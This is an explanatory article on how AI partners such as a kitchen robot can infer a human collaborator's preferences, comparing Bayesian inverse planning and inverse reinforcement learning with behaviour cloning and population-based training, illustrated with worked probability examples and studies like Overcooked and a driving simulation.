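# Inferring a human partner's preferences in human-AI teams

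## Theory of mind, preferences and strategies

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, preferences and intentions, to another agent. People cannot observe these states directly, but they routinely infer them from behaviour. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting her pockets in front of a locked door concludes that she wants to go in and believes she has the key on her. An AI system that works with a person needs some of this ability, because people rarely say what they want before they start doing it. Most of all, it needs to infer preferences, which describe what an agent wants and are written as a goal or as scores that rank outcomes from better to worse.

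### Where the term comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in their work with a chimpanzee. They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual can predict behaviour by attributing them.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests and commercial television, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. When the tape was frozen, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

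Premack and Woodruff admitted that this result could not show why Sarah chose as she did. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or choosing what she would do herself in the cage. So they filmed the problems again with a different actor. When the actor was Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the photograph with the good outcome eight times out of eight. When it was Bill, whom she had shown no affection, she chose it twice out of eight, and otherwise picked pictures of Bill failing or having a mishap. This is evidence against the idea that she was merely putting herself in the actor's place. It does not show that she was predicting what Bill would do, since she may have been picking what she wanted to happen to him. The experimenters were in roughly the same position as Sarah watching the man in the cage, since they could see her choices but had to infer the reasons for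 them.

Premack and Woodruff also drew a lasting distinction between attributing purpose and attributing knowledge. A creature could have a theory of mind restricted to purpose, which covers what another individual is trying to achieve but not what that individual knows. Purpose proved easier to study. When they tested whether Sarah credited an adult and a small child with different knowledge, they learned little, partly because, as they recalled afterwards, children of four and a half can do all six of the tasks they had filmed.

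Human development suggests that the ability to infer what someone wants is partly separate from the ability to infer what they believe. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022), a review, describes infants of 12 to 18 months who watched an adult hunt for a marker that had rolled off the table, then pointed to it or fetched it. Yet children only begin to grasp that other people's beliefs differ from their own at three or four, and do not handle false beliefs reliably until five or six. A good guess about what somebody wants therefore seems to be enough for a fair amount of useful help.

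### What a team adds

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system whose actions jointly determine how well a task goes. The AI's best move depends on what the person does next, and the person decides what counts as doing the task well. When an AI system works alone, its designers choose the goal and can score the system by how well it reaches that goal.

Researchers use the phrase "human-AI team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers and found that one definition covered five quite different kinds of team. They list interdependence, meaning how far each member's results depend on what the others do, among the features that separate a team from a person with a tool. Its degrees range from members adding their separate contributions together, to one having to wait for another to finish, to two going back and forth, as a cook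 and a helper do in a kitchen.

Most definitions also require a common goal. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) takes this requirement from a 1992 definition of human teams, which also includes role assignments and interdependence. Hughes and Habli ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. Preference inference offers one concrete answer, in which designers measure the AI's success by the person's preferences and leave the AI to estimate them.

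People also need to understand the AI they work with. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) restates a requirement from older research on automation that people must be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. It also warns that calling an AI a teammate does not establish that the pair will perform well. People also change their behaviour in response to the system they are working with, a complication that *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) raises for engineers. For example, a cook who sees a robot reach for the lettuce may do something they would not have done alone.

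### A cook, a robot and two dishes

Suppose a robot is helping a cook who wants to make either soup or salad but has not said which. The cook may fetch an onion, which is for soup, a lettuce, which is for salad, or a knife, which both dishes need. If the robot could tell which dish the cook had in mind, it could put on a pot of water or get out the salad bowl.

Four terms are enough to describe this exactly.

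A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the cook and the robot are standing, what is on the counter, and what is already chopped. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as fetching the onion, and usually leads to a new state.

A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how good it is according to an agent's own preferences. For a cook who wants soup, a finished soup might be worth 10, a finished salad 2, and each trip across the kitchen −1. For a cook who wants salad, the salad would be worth 10 and the soup 2. These numbers describe which dish the cook prefers and how strongly, relative to the effort of making it, but they need not exist in the cook's head.

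A *strategy*, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. For example, a cook making soup might fetch an onion if there is none on the counter, fetch the knife if there is an onion but no knife, and chop if both are there. This strategy follows from the cook's reward function and the layout of the kitchen. If the onion is already on the counter, the cook will fetch the knife first, but will want soup just as much. Whether a partner should estimate the strategy or the preferences behind it is an important practical choice.

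A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a model of how actions change the state, and rewards or costs. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a restaurant's head chef, with the staff, burners and ingredients as the state. They point out that sending a line cook for two raw eggs furthers both a frittata and a soufflé. Similarly, an observer who sees a cook pick up a knife learns almost nothing about whether the cook is making soup or salad, because the knife is useful for both.

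### Running planning backwards

A planning model predicts what a person will do from their beliefs and desires. Given a kitchen and a wish for soup, for example, it produces a sequence of actions. Ho and Griffiths call this kind of model a forward model. An inverse model infers the beliefs and desires from the actions. The robot needs an inverse model, and the usual way to get one is to build a forward model and run it in reverse.

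Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, does the reversing. For each candidate preference, take how probable it was before the cook moved. Multiply that by how likely a cook with that preference would be to make the move the robot has just seen. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

P(preference | action, situation) ∝ P(action | preference, situation) × P(preference | situation)

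The last term is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability after it. The middle term comes from the *human model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to take each action, given their preferences. The following human model for the cook's first move uses invented figures.

| The cook fetches | if the cook wants soup | if the cook wants salad |
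|---|---|---|
| an onion | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a lettuce | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| a knife | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 0.1 entries allow for people who put raw onion in a salad, and for cooks who pick up the wrong thing. If soup and salad start out equally probable and the cook fetches an onion, soup scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and salad 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, soup has a probability of about 0.86. An action is informative only to the extent that its probability differs between the candidate preferences. If the cook fetches the knife, the probabilities stay at one half each, because both kinds of cook are equally likely to do that.

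The result also depends on the prior. On a hot day, when the robot assigns salad a prior probability of 0.8, the same onion raises the probability of soup only from 0.2 to 0.6.

Inferring a person's goal from their actions is harder than predicting their actions from a goal, and the calculation is the smallest part of the difficulty. A goal more or less determines a plan, but many goals can lead to the same action. A cook who fetches an onion, for example, may intend to throw it away. Baker and colleagues compare the difficulty with vision, in which the brain has to recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image that many different scenes could have produced. In both cases the answer depends on what the observer already assumes. When inferring goals, these assumptions are the list of candidate goals, the prior over them, and the model of how the person acts.

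The kitchen example also assumes that the cook knows where everything is. Without that assumption, an observer has to consider the cook's beliefs as well as preferences. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a simulated diner choosing between restaurants. The diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, gets close enough to see that it is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese, leaving an open Mexican restaurant untried. The sensible reading is that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Gelpí and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o estimate how likely each move was under each of twenty hypotheses, and combined the estimates by Bayesian inference. This method gave the sensible reading a probability of 48.4 per cent. Asked directly for the probabilities,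 GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent. Two other ways of prompting the model made it more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, a conclusion that fits where the diner ended up but ignores what the diner could see on the way.

### Two traditions that met

Two groups of researchers arrived at this backward calculation for different reasons.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives a reward function and has to learn a strategy that earns as much reward as possible. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the opposite problem of inferring the reward function from the behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to the forum LessWrong, Russell had two motives: people and animals have no reward function that can be observed directly, and a machine that learns a task from demonstrations could use an estimate of the demonstrator's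 reward as an intermediate step.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first well-known mathematical treatment of the problem. They assumed that an observed strategy was optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Many reward functions meet this condition. For example, one that is zero everywhere makes all strategies optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the reward function that sets the observed strategy furthest apart from the inferior ones. This makes the problem efficiently solvable but does not guarantee that the selected reward function is the agent's actual one.

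Cognitive scientists were also studying how people infer each other's goals. Baker and colleagues suggested that people expect others to pursue their goals more or less efficiently, and use Bayes' rule to infer those goals from the actions they observe. They called this inverse planning. Earlier computational models, including Ng and Russell's, had made similar assumptions, but nobody had compared the models with human judgements.

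Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They described the dot as an alien heading for one of the goals, paused the animation at various points, and asked how likely each goal was. While the dot was on a stretch of path that led equally well to goals A and B, people were split between the two, and once it turned towards one they settled on that goal. In some versions, a wall across the maze had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people judged B less likely well before the dot turned towards any goal, because they were considering what it would have done had it wanted B. In the same way, a cook who walks straight past the lettuce reveals something about what they want to make.

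The model that best fitted these judgements assumed that an agent moves efficiently towards a goal that occasionally changes. It did better than a simple rule based only on the latest move. This is good evidence about how people interpret dots moving in mazes, but the experiment gave participants only three possible goals, so the result may not carry over to a kitchen, where there are far more. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to infer what an agent wants, believes and can see together from its movements.

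Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argued that research on theory of mind and on inverse reinforcement learning describes the same computation. An agent's beliefs correspond to the model of the world in a reinforcement learning system, its desires to the reward function, and its intentions to the strategy that these two produce. An observer can predict what someone will do by running the model forwards with the beliefs and desires they suppose the person has, and can infer the person's mental states from their behavior by inverting it.

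The correspondence is loose. Jara-Ettinger concedes that researchers hardly agree on how to match the parts, and that different studies have read the reward function as a goal, a desire, or an intention tied to one context. Seven years later, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind for AI, report a "ravine" between scientists and engineers over what theory of mind is and whether its basis in living creatures matters for artificial ones. These questions matter to psychologists, but someone building the kitchen robot can make a lot of progress without answering them, provided the estimated reward function ranks soup and salad as the cook would and keeps doing so when the kitchen changes.

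## Deciding whether to infer preferences or predict the strategy

Suppose two cooks use the same kitchen on different days, and both always take their onions from the left shelf, one because it is near and the other because it holds the organic onions. A robot that has watched them for a month has identical records of the two. If someone then moves the organic onions to the right shelf, the second cook will probably switch shelves and the first probably won't, but the robot can't tell from its records which cook will switch.

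A robot that predicts from the record will expect both cooks to go left again. It will be equally confident about both and wrong about one. A robot that infers preferences keeps two possible explanations for each cook's choices, a wish for a near shelf and a wish for organic onions. Both explanations fit every trip of the past month equally well, so the robot cannot yet tell the cooks apart and gives each a probability of about one half of going left. This forecast is less definite, but it fairly reflects what a month of watching has established. It also improves quickly. If each kind of cook picks the shelf that suits them nine times in ten, a single trip to the right raises the probability that this cook wants organic onions from 0.5 to 0.9.

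### What each kind of model estimates

In symbols, a strategy π follows from the person's reward function R and the kitchen they are standing in:

π = plan(R, kitchen)

Here "plan" stands for whatever process turns what the person wants into what the person does. A builder can estimate π directly from recorded actions, most simply by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy the actions without modelling their purpose. Or the builder can estimate R and recompute π whenever the kitchen changes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas inverse reinforcement learning estimates which features of the route mattered to the driver and recovers a reward function that can then produce a new strategy.

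Strictly speaking, the two cooks had different strategies, even though their recorded behaviour was the same. A strategy covers every situation that could arise, and the cooks would act differently if the organic onions were on the right. Observed behaviour shows only what a person does in the situations that came up, so a model has to fill in the rest of the strategy.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys ways to predict another agent's actions. The simplest, which dates from 1951, counts how often the agent has taken each action. Keeping separate counts for different circumstances makes them more useful, but someone has to choose which circumstances to distinguish. The predictions are unreliable if there are too few, and the model learns too slowly if there are too many. If a cook's choice might depend on ten features of the kitchen, each with four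 possible values, the model needs counts for 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

Another method treats a new situation like the most similar old one, so it needs a measure of similarity. If the organic onions have moved, the kitchen is effectively the same for the cook who wants a near shelf but different for the other cook. To predict both cooks correctly, the measure would already have to include their preferences. Albrecht and Stone argue more generally that none of these methods represents what the other agent prefers, which makes it hard to generalize from the agent's past actions to new situations. As an alternative, they describe estimating the agent's reward function.

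This works only if the preference stays the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, recommends behaviour cloning for predictions close to the situations in the data, and inverse reinforcement learning where some part of the reward, such as a liking for safe roads, should still apply when the destination or road network changes. One model in the review, fitted to taxi journeys in Shanghai, predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. That does not show that the same reward function would hold in another city, because an estimated reward can include the effects of local congestion or sensor errors, and it will then predict poorly elsewhere. Similarly, if a stack of boxes blocked the right shelf all month, a robot that did not account for the boxes would conclude that the cook dislikes that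 shelf.

### The case for learning preferences

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) explains why an agent that wants to cooperate should consider preferences at all. It first concedes that an agent needs only sufficient knowledge of another agent's strategy to find and maintain a cooperative arrangement. If the robot knew what the cook would do in every situation, including how the cook would respond to each of its possible actions, it could choose its own best action without considering why the cook acts that way.

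But they consider it "generally implausible" that anyone could learn a strategy this well from behaviour alone. Nobody can observe a strategy directly, the other agent may have reasons to disguise it, and most games have far too many possible strategies to search. A cook with six possible actions in each of a hundred situations has 6¹⁰⁰ possible strategies, a number with 78 digits, even if the cook never acts at random. The running example has only two candidate preferences, soup and salad. A realistic list would be longer, but it would not grow sixfold with every new situation. Disguise is much less of a worry when the two agents are on the same side, but the other two difficulties remain.

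Dafoe and colleagues therefore advise agents to learn the causes of behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and private information. They also distinguish maintaining an arrangement from reaching a new one. A sports team can learn to coordinate through training, without any player needing a theory of why the others run where they do. But two partners who would both gain from dividing the work differently have no experience of the new division, so each has to reason about how the other will respond to it.

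Their simplest illustration is a game for two players, Row and Column, who each choose C or D. They describe the players as researchers deciding which problem to work on. The same payoffs also fit the kitchen, with the robot as Row, the cook as Column, C for starting on soup and D for starting on salad. The robot is content with either dish as long as both work on the same one, but the cook prefers soup. In each cell, the robot's payoff comes first.

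| | Cook plays C (soup) | Cook plays D (salad) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays C (soup) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Robot plays D (salad) | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that the cook plays C. The robot can then expect the following:

- from C: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.1) = 1.1p − 0.1
- from D: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

C is the better choice when 1.1p − 0.1 is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.52. A robot that knows nothing about the cook and sets p at 0.5 expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it starts on the salad, while the cook starts on the soup. The robot gets 0 and the cook gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

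The robot could get p over the threshold by watching the cook play this game several times or by looking at the cook's payoffs. If the robot plays C, the cook gets 1 from C and 0 from D. If the robot plays D, the cook gets 0.5 from C and 0 from D. C is therefore dominant, meaning it is better for the cook whatever the robot does. A robot that knows the cook's preferences can choose C before it has seen the cook move. The cook doesn't have to be very sensible, since taking the better action only six times in ten still puts p above the threshold.

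Knowing a partner's preferences is not always enough to predict what they will do. Dafoe and colleagues contrast this game with the Stag Hunt, in which each player gets 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 for hunting hare, but a player who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Each should hunt the stag if the probability that the other will do so is above about 0.55. But the other player's payoffs don't determine that probability, because their best choice depends on what they expect the first player to do. The players need to talk, or to have a habit they can both rely on. Small problems of this kind come up all day in a kitchen. Two people carrying pans round a counter both want to avoid a collision, but neither may care which way round they go, so a robot that knew all their preferences could still walk into them.

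### What a driving simulation measured

If the argument from the size of the strategy space is right, a model built on preferences should need less data to learn. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues tested this in a simulation of human-robot interaction (HRI) in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019). A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes. Trucks ahead occupy the middle and right lanes, and a person is driving behind the robot in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane ahead of the person, who will slow down to make space. Waiting for the person to pass loses time. Swamy and colleagues chose this task because it depends on predicting how the person will respond to the robot.

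They compared three learners. The preference-based learner assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The features φ measure things like closeness to other cars, distance from the edge of the lane and progress along the road, and the weights θ express how much the driver cares about each. The learner estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, and could then calculate the driver's best response to any plan the robot was considering. The black-box learner used a neural network to predict the driver's moves from the recent history and the robot's plan, without assuming anything about what the driver wanted. The model-free learner did not predict the driver's behavior, and learned by trial and error which of its own actions worked.

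Before the test, the preference-based and black-box learners both trained on data from a driver alone on the road. The preference-based robot merged in front of the person from the start, because its reward function already contained a term for keeping clear of other cars. The black-box learner's data contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot waited. Swamy and colleagues gave it recordings of a robot driving at constant speed near the person, then let it gather its own data. Neither helped, the second because the robot never tried to merge and so gathered no examples of the person making room. The black-box learner caught up only when they supplied data from ideal merges, which they could compute because they had programmed the driver themselves. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data as the preference-based learner. The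 model-free learner never came close, even with several orders of magnitude more data.

The tenfold advantage is a best case, because no real people took part and the simulated driver behaved exactly as the preference-based learner assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore altered the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only one step ahead, one panicked when another car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The preference-based learner still did better at first, and in most cases the black-box learner later matched it but did not surpass it.

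Swamy and colleagues explain that some of this was luck. The robot planned only a short way ahead, and merging was not worthwhile over that distance. But the preference-based learner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, which made merging look worthwhile. The robot merged and did better over the whole journey as a result. In an earlier version of the experiment, almost any wrong prediction would have led to the right plan, so the researchers replaced the task. They expect that black-box models will usually perform better in the end, given enough data of the right kind.

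They also trained the learners on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The preference-based learner generally transferred better, though several of the altered drivers were slower, which made its usual manoeuvre easier. The more durable lesson is that the black-box learner needed data containing strong reactions, because it could not extrapolate from mild ones. The preference-based learner could, because a preference for keeping some distance implies braking when a car pulls in ahead. But if its early training had given collision avoidance no weight and the later data had shown no reactions, it would have been no better at predicting strong reactions.

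### When everybody already knows the goal

Much research on human-AI teams has instead concentrated on what people do. Its most common test environment is also a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The AI has no preferences to infer, because the rules already define success, but it has to learn how people play.

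Researchers have often trained game-playing AI by self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help the AI, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that chooses a path worth 8 because it assumes its partner will make the best next move, but gets 1 when the partner does not.

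The researchers recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, used behaviour cloning to make a model of a human player, and trained an AI to play well with that model. Sixty people then each played with one AI. In three of the kitchens, the AI trained with the human model scored higher than AIs trained by self-play or in a population of other AIs. In the other two, it roughly matched the better of them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the AIs trained without human data usually played as if traffic would go one way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The AI trained with the human model could lead or follow. A model of people's preferences alone would leave out this kind of knowledge about how they move around the kitchen.

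Carroll and colleagues needed only sixteen games of data because they trained a separate AI for each kitchen and tested it in the same one. The cloned player still sometimes repeated one action forever, so they added a rule that made it move at random when stuck. In two of the kitchens it was a poor model of real players, and the AI trained with it did less well there. Swamy and colleagues describe the underlying weakness. Each mistake by a copying model can lead to a situation that the training data did not cover, so with an error rate of ε, prediction errors can grow as εT² over T steps, and doubling the length of the forecast can quadruple the total error.

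Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used the same recordings to test whether a model that starts from the known goal could predict people as well as cloning does. The standard model of this type assumes that people mostly choose the better action and otherwise make random mistakes. It predicted people no better than chance in all three kitchens they tested. The players' departures from the best play were habits, but the model treated each one as an independent random error. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, someone takes the longer route to work four days in a row, and the standard model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day.

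Their own model assigns probabilities to whole strategies, giving higher probabilities to those that serve the goal better, and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes play. Within a single game of less than three minutes, it predicted people's behavior nearly as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on far more play. This makes the choice between inferring preferences and predicting strategy less sharp. A correct reward function can be useless for prediction if it is paired with a poor model of how people act. But a builder who knows the goal can learn someone's habits in minutes, whereas copying them from scratch would take many recorded games.

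### Practising with many partners in many kitchens

More recent work often doesn't use recordings of people. The aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes how researchers expose an AI to varied partner behavior during training. Some build populations of independently trained partners or sample from a learned range of partner strategies, and others vary the environment so that partners behave differently.

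Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners by self-play across randomly generated Overcooked kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each, so the set included weak partners as well as good ones. A new agent then trained with all of them in generated kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could not do well without anticipating its partner.

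Seventy-three people played with this new agent and five other agents in two kitchens that the new agent had not trained on. Four of the other agents had trained on those kitchens, but the new agent still earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had overcome the weakness of Carroll and colleagues' agents without inferring preferences.

However, only the positions of the onions, pots and serving hatches varied. Every partner in every kitchen wanted as much soup as possible. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal state tracked how skilled its partner was. With a weak partner, it put its onion where that would get at least one soup cooking, and with a strong one it used the nearest pot. They add that it picked up broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions. Nothing in this training would have taught it to notice a partner who wanted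 something other than soup. Laidlaw and Dragan had made the same criticism of training with populations of partners, which produces no explicit model of the person from which a builder could infer preferences.

The simulated partners must also resemble real ones. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. Agents trained with these partners did not perform worse when paired with partners generated in a different way, while agents from two established population methods did. The constrained partners behaved broadly like real players but varied less, and the experiment with real people has not yet been run.

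### Behaviour as code

People follow routines for much of the day, and predicting what they will do does not always require knowing what they want. Without knowing a pedestrian's destination, we can still predict that they will wait for the green light and then cross. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such routines as computer programs. Its system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of someone's actions and prompts it to write many short Python programs that could have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the record, and predicts the next action by running the likeliest ones and combining their outputs.

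A strategy model can do more than copy the cook's past actions. It can follow the cook to a new shelf if one of its programs refers to what the cook cares about. Suppose one program is "go to the left shelf" and another is "go to the shelf that holds the organic onions". ROTE gives the action that a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With ε at 0.1 and six possible actions, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each other action gets 0.02. While the organic onions are on the left, both programs fit equally well. If the onions move to the right shelf, a single trip there favours the organic onion program by 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1.

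Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world in which players move coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten routines, and twenty-five others watched the first twenty steps and predicted what would come next. ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as the human observers. It did better than behaviour cloning, inverse planning with a language model, and asking a language model directly. Across their experiments, it was as much as 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives. Its programs also worked in new layouts, though less accurately.

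The human players were following routines the experimenters had given them, which suits a method that looks for routines. Even so, human observers predicted the player's actions much better than ROTE when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE predicted the next steps of simulated agents doing household chores better than the methods it was compared with, so it can handle some purposeful behaviour. But it predicts only actions. A program that correctly predicts the cook will go to the organic onions doesn't show what the cook would want if there were none left, or how much further they would walk for organic ones.

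### How to choose

A builder should start from preferences when data is scarce, provided they can make a reasonable list of what people in that setting care about. With plenty of data, a strategy model will probably do as well and may do better. How much data is enough depends more on the variety of situations it covers than on the hours recorded. A month of trips to the left shelf didn't show what the person would do when the onions moved, and Swamy and colleagues' black-box learner could have trained on cautious driving indefinitely without learning that people make room.

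If the task won't change, copying takes little effort and is often good enough. If only the layout will change, training in many kitchens or a program with the right condition may be enough. Inferring preferences matters more when a change affects people differently depending on what they want, as it did with the two cooks.

The choice depends mostly on the AI's job. A robot that only has to keep out of the cook's way needs to predict where the cook will be in the next few seconds. Prediction is also largely enough when everyone already agrees on the goal, as in Overcooked. But a robot that serves the cook's aims has to pursue whatever the cook wants without already knowing what that is. Dafoe and colleagues' concession that knowing the strategy would be enough does not cover this robot, because it assumes that an agent knows its own goal. Even with a perfect forecast of the cook's movements,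 the robot would not know which of its possible actions the cook would welcome, especially if the cook has never done any of them. It also could not distinguish the cook's habits from mistakes. If the cook regularly forgets to put the water on, a strategy model will learn to expect cold water, but the robot needs an estimate of what the cook wants to work out that it should turn on the stove.

| The robot's job | What to estimate |
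|---|---|
| Keep clear of a cook in a familiar kitchen | The strategy, from recorded actions |
| Help make an agreed soup with strangers in new kitchens | The strategy, by practising with varied partners and layouts |
| Get things ready for a cook who has not named the dish | The preferences |
| Do the same for a cook with firm habits | The preferences, and the habits as well |

Real kitchens mostly need the last of these, and Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrids that would rely on assumptions about preferences while data are scarce and become more flexible as data accumulate. A robot can also use the two estimates for different purposes at the same time. It can fetch the organic onions because it has inferred that the cook wants them, and put them on the left of the counter because the cook always reaches there.

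## Listing the preferences a partner could have

Suppose the kitchen robot's list of possible dishes contains only soup and salad, but the cook wants an omelette. The cook fetches eggs. Few soups or salads contain eggs, so we might assume that a cook making soup would fetch them first one time in a hundred, and a cook making salad four times in a hundred. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives salad a probability of 0.8, and the robot gets out the salad bowl. Neither dish explains the eggs well, but the 0.8 doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed dishes with each other and rescales their scores to add up to one.

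One remedy is to add a candidate called "something else". Suppose its prior is 0.1, soup and salad each have 0.45, and a cook making something else is equally likely to start with any of ten ingredients. After the cook fetches eggs, the probability of salad is 0.55 and that of something else is 0.31. If the cook then fetches butter, which is as unusual as eggs for both soup and salad, something else rises to 0.57 and becomes the most probable candidate. The robot still doesn't know what to fetch, but it has a reason not to get out the salad bowl.

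### Goals, weights and structured goals

The simplest set of candidates is a short list of goals. Computing with it is quick because each action takes one multiplication per goal, and anyone can read the result. But the list can't express how much the cook wants each dish. A cook who would happily switch to salad if the onions ran out looks the same as one who would go to the shop for more.

Weights on features, like those in the driving simulation, can express this. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, call this the canonical approach and trace it to earlier work on modelling opponents in chess. Suppose a cook gives 10 points to a warm dish and 5 to a fresh one, and subtracts 0.1 for each minute of work. A warm soup that takes 40 minutes scores 6, and a fresh salad that takes 10 minutes scores 4. The same weights give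 13 to a warm, fresh lentil salad that takes 20 minutes, even if the robot has never seen the cook make one.

Weights can't express a preference about anything the builder left out of the features, such as celery. They also handle combinations badly. Most cooks who would be content with either soup or salad don't want to make both, but a weighted sum gives the two together 10 points, more than either alone. The builder can add a feature for "a second dish", but every such combination needs its own feature, and ten ingredients make 45 pairs. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of weights. If each weight can take five values, three weights give 125 candidates and ten give almost ten million.

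Structured goals combine simpler ones with words like "and", "or", "then" and "without". For example, "an onion or a leek, then stock, and no celery" is easier to write as a structured goal than as a sum. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) studied how observers attribute such desires in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*. There are too many possible structured goals to list. Twenty ingredients can form more than a million sets, even ignoring the order of the steps, and in the building game Minecraft almost any structure could be the goal. A program therefore has to generate promising candidates as it goes, and may never generate the right one. A structured goal is also either met or not met, so the program's designer still needs numbers to represent how much effort it is worth.

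For the kitchen robot, a list of dishes, each with a score, and a penalty for effort is probably a good start. Structured goals become worthwhile when cooks regularly combine ingredients in ways the builder didn't foresee.

### Setting the prior

Each candidate also needs a prior probability. A candidate with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the cook does, which has the same effect as leaving it off the list. A small prior does much less harm. If omelette starts at 0.01, and each of the cook's actions is six times as likely for an omelette as for anything else, three actions raise it to 0.69.

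If every candidate gets the same prior, the result depends on how the builder divided up the list. For example, if the candidates are soup, green salad, Greek salad and potato salad, equal priors make the robot 75 per cent confident of salad before the cook has moved. It is better to base the priors on what the cook has made before, or at first on records of other cooks. For structured goals, builders often give shorter descriptions higher priors, so "onion soup" gets a higher prior than "onion soup, except on Tuesdays". This is a sensible way to choose between goals that explain the cook's behaviour equally well, though it can't do everything people have hoped.

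### Preferences about who does what

People who work together care about who does each job as well as how it turns out. A cook may want soup and also want to do the chopping. A robot that has inferred only that the cook wants soup may chop all the onions and annoy the cook.

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, describe a person unloading a dishwasher with a robot. The person trusts the robot with cutlery but not with glasses or china, while the robot can handle plates most safely because they stand upright. Zhao and colleagues score the team by adding three rewards together:

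team reward = task reward + robot's reward + person's reward

The task reward is for completing the task. The robot's reward reflects which actions suit its abilities, and the person's reward reflects which actions the person would like to contribute. The robot knows the task reward and its own, and has to infer the person's.

The test used a simulated tidying task with three types of object, some of which were too heavy for one partner to move alone. The candidate preferences were the 24 ways of matching four known numbers to the person's four possible actions. The robot was therefore given the strengths of the person's preferences, which it would not have in a real kitchen, and only had to work out which number belonged to which action.

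Five people then tried a similar task with several versions of the robot. In the third and last round, teams earned 72 per cent of the best possible total when the robot kept the rewards separate, and 86 per cent when it also chose some actions to learn more about the person. They earned 62 per cent when the robot learned a single combined reward. These results are encouraging, but five people are too few to show that separating the rewards caused the difference, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests.

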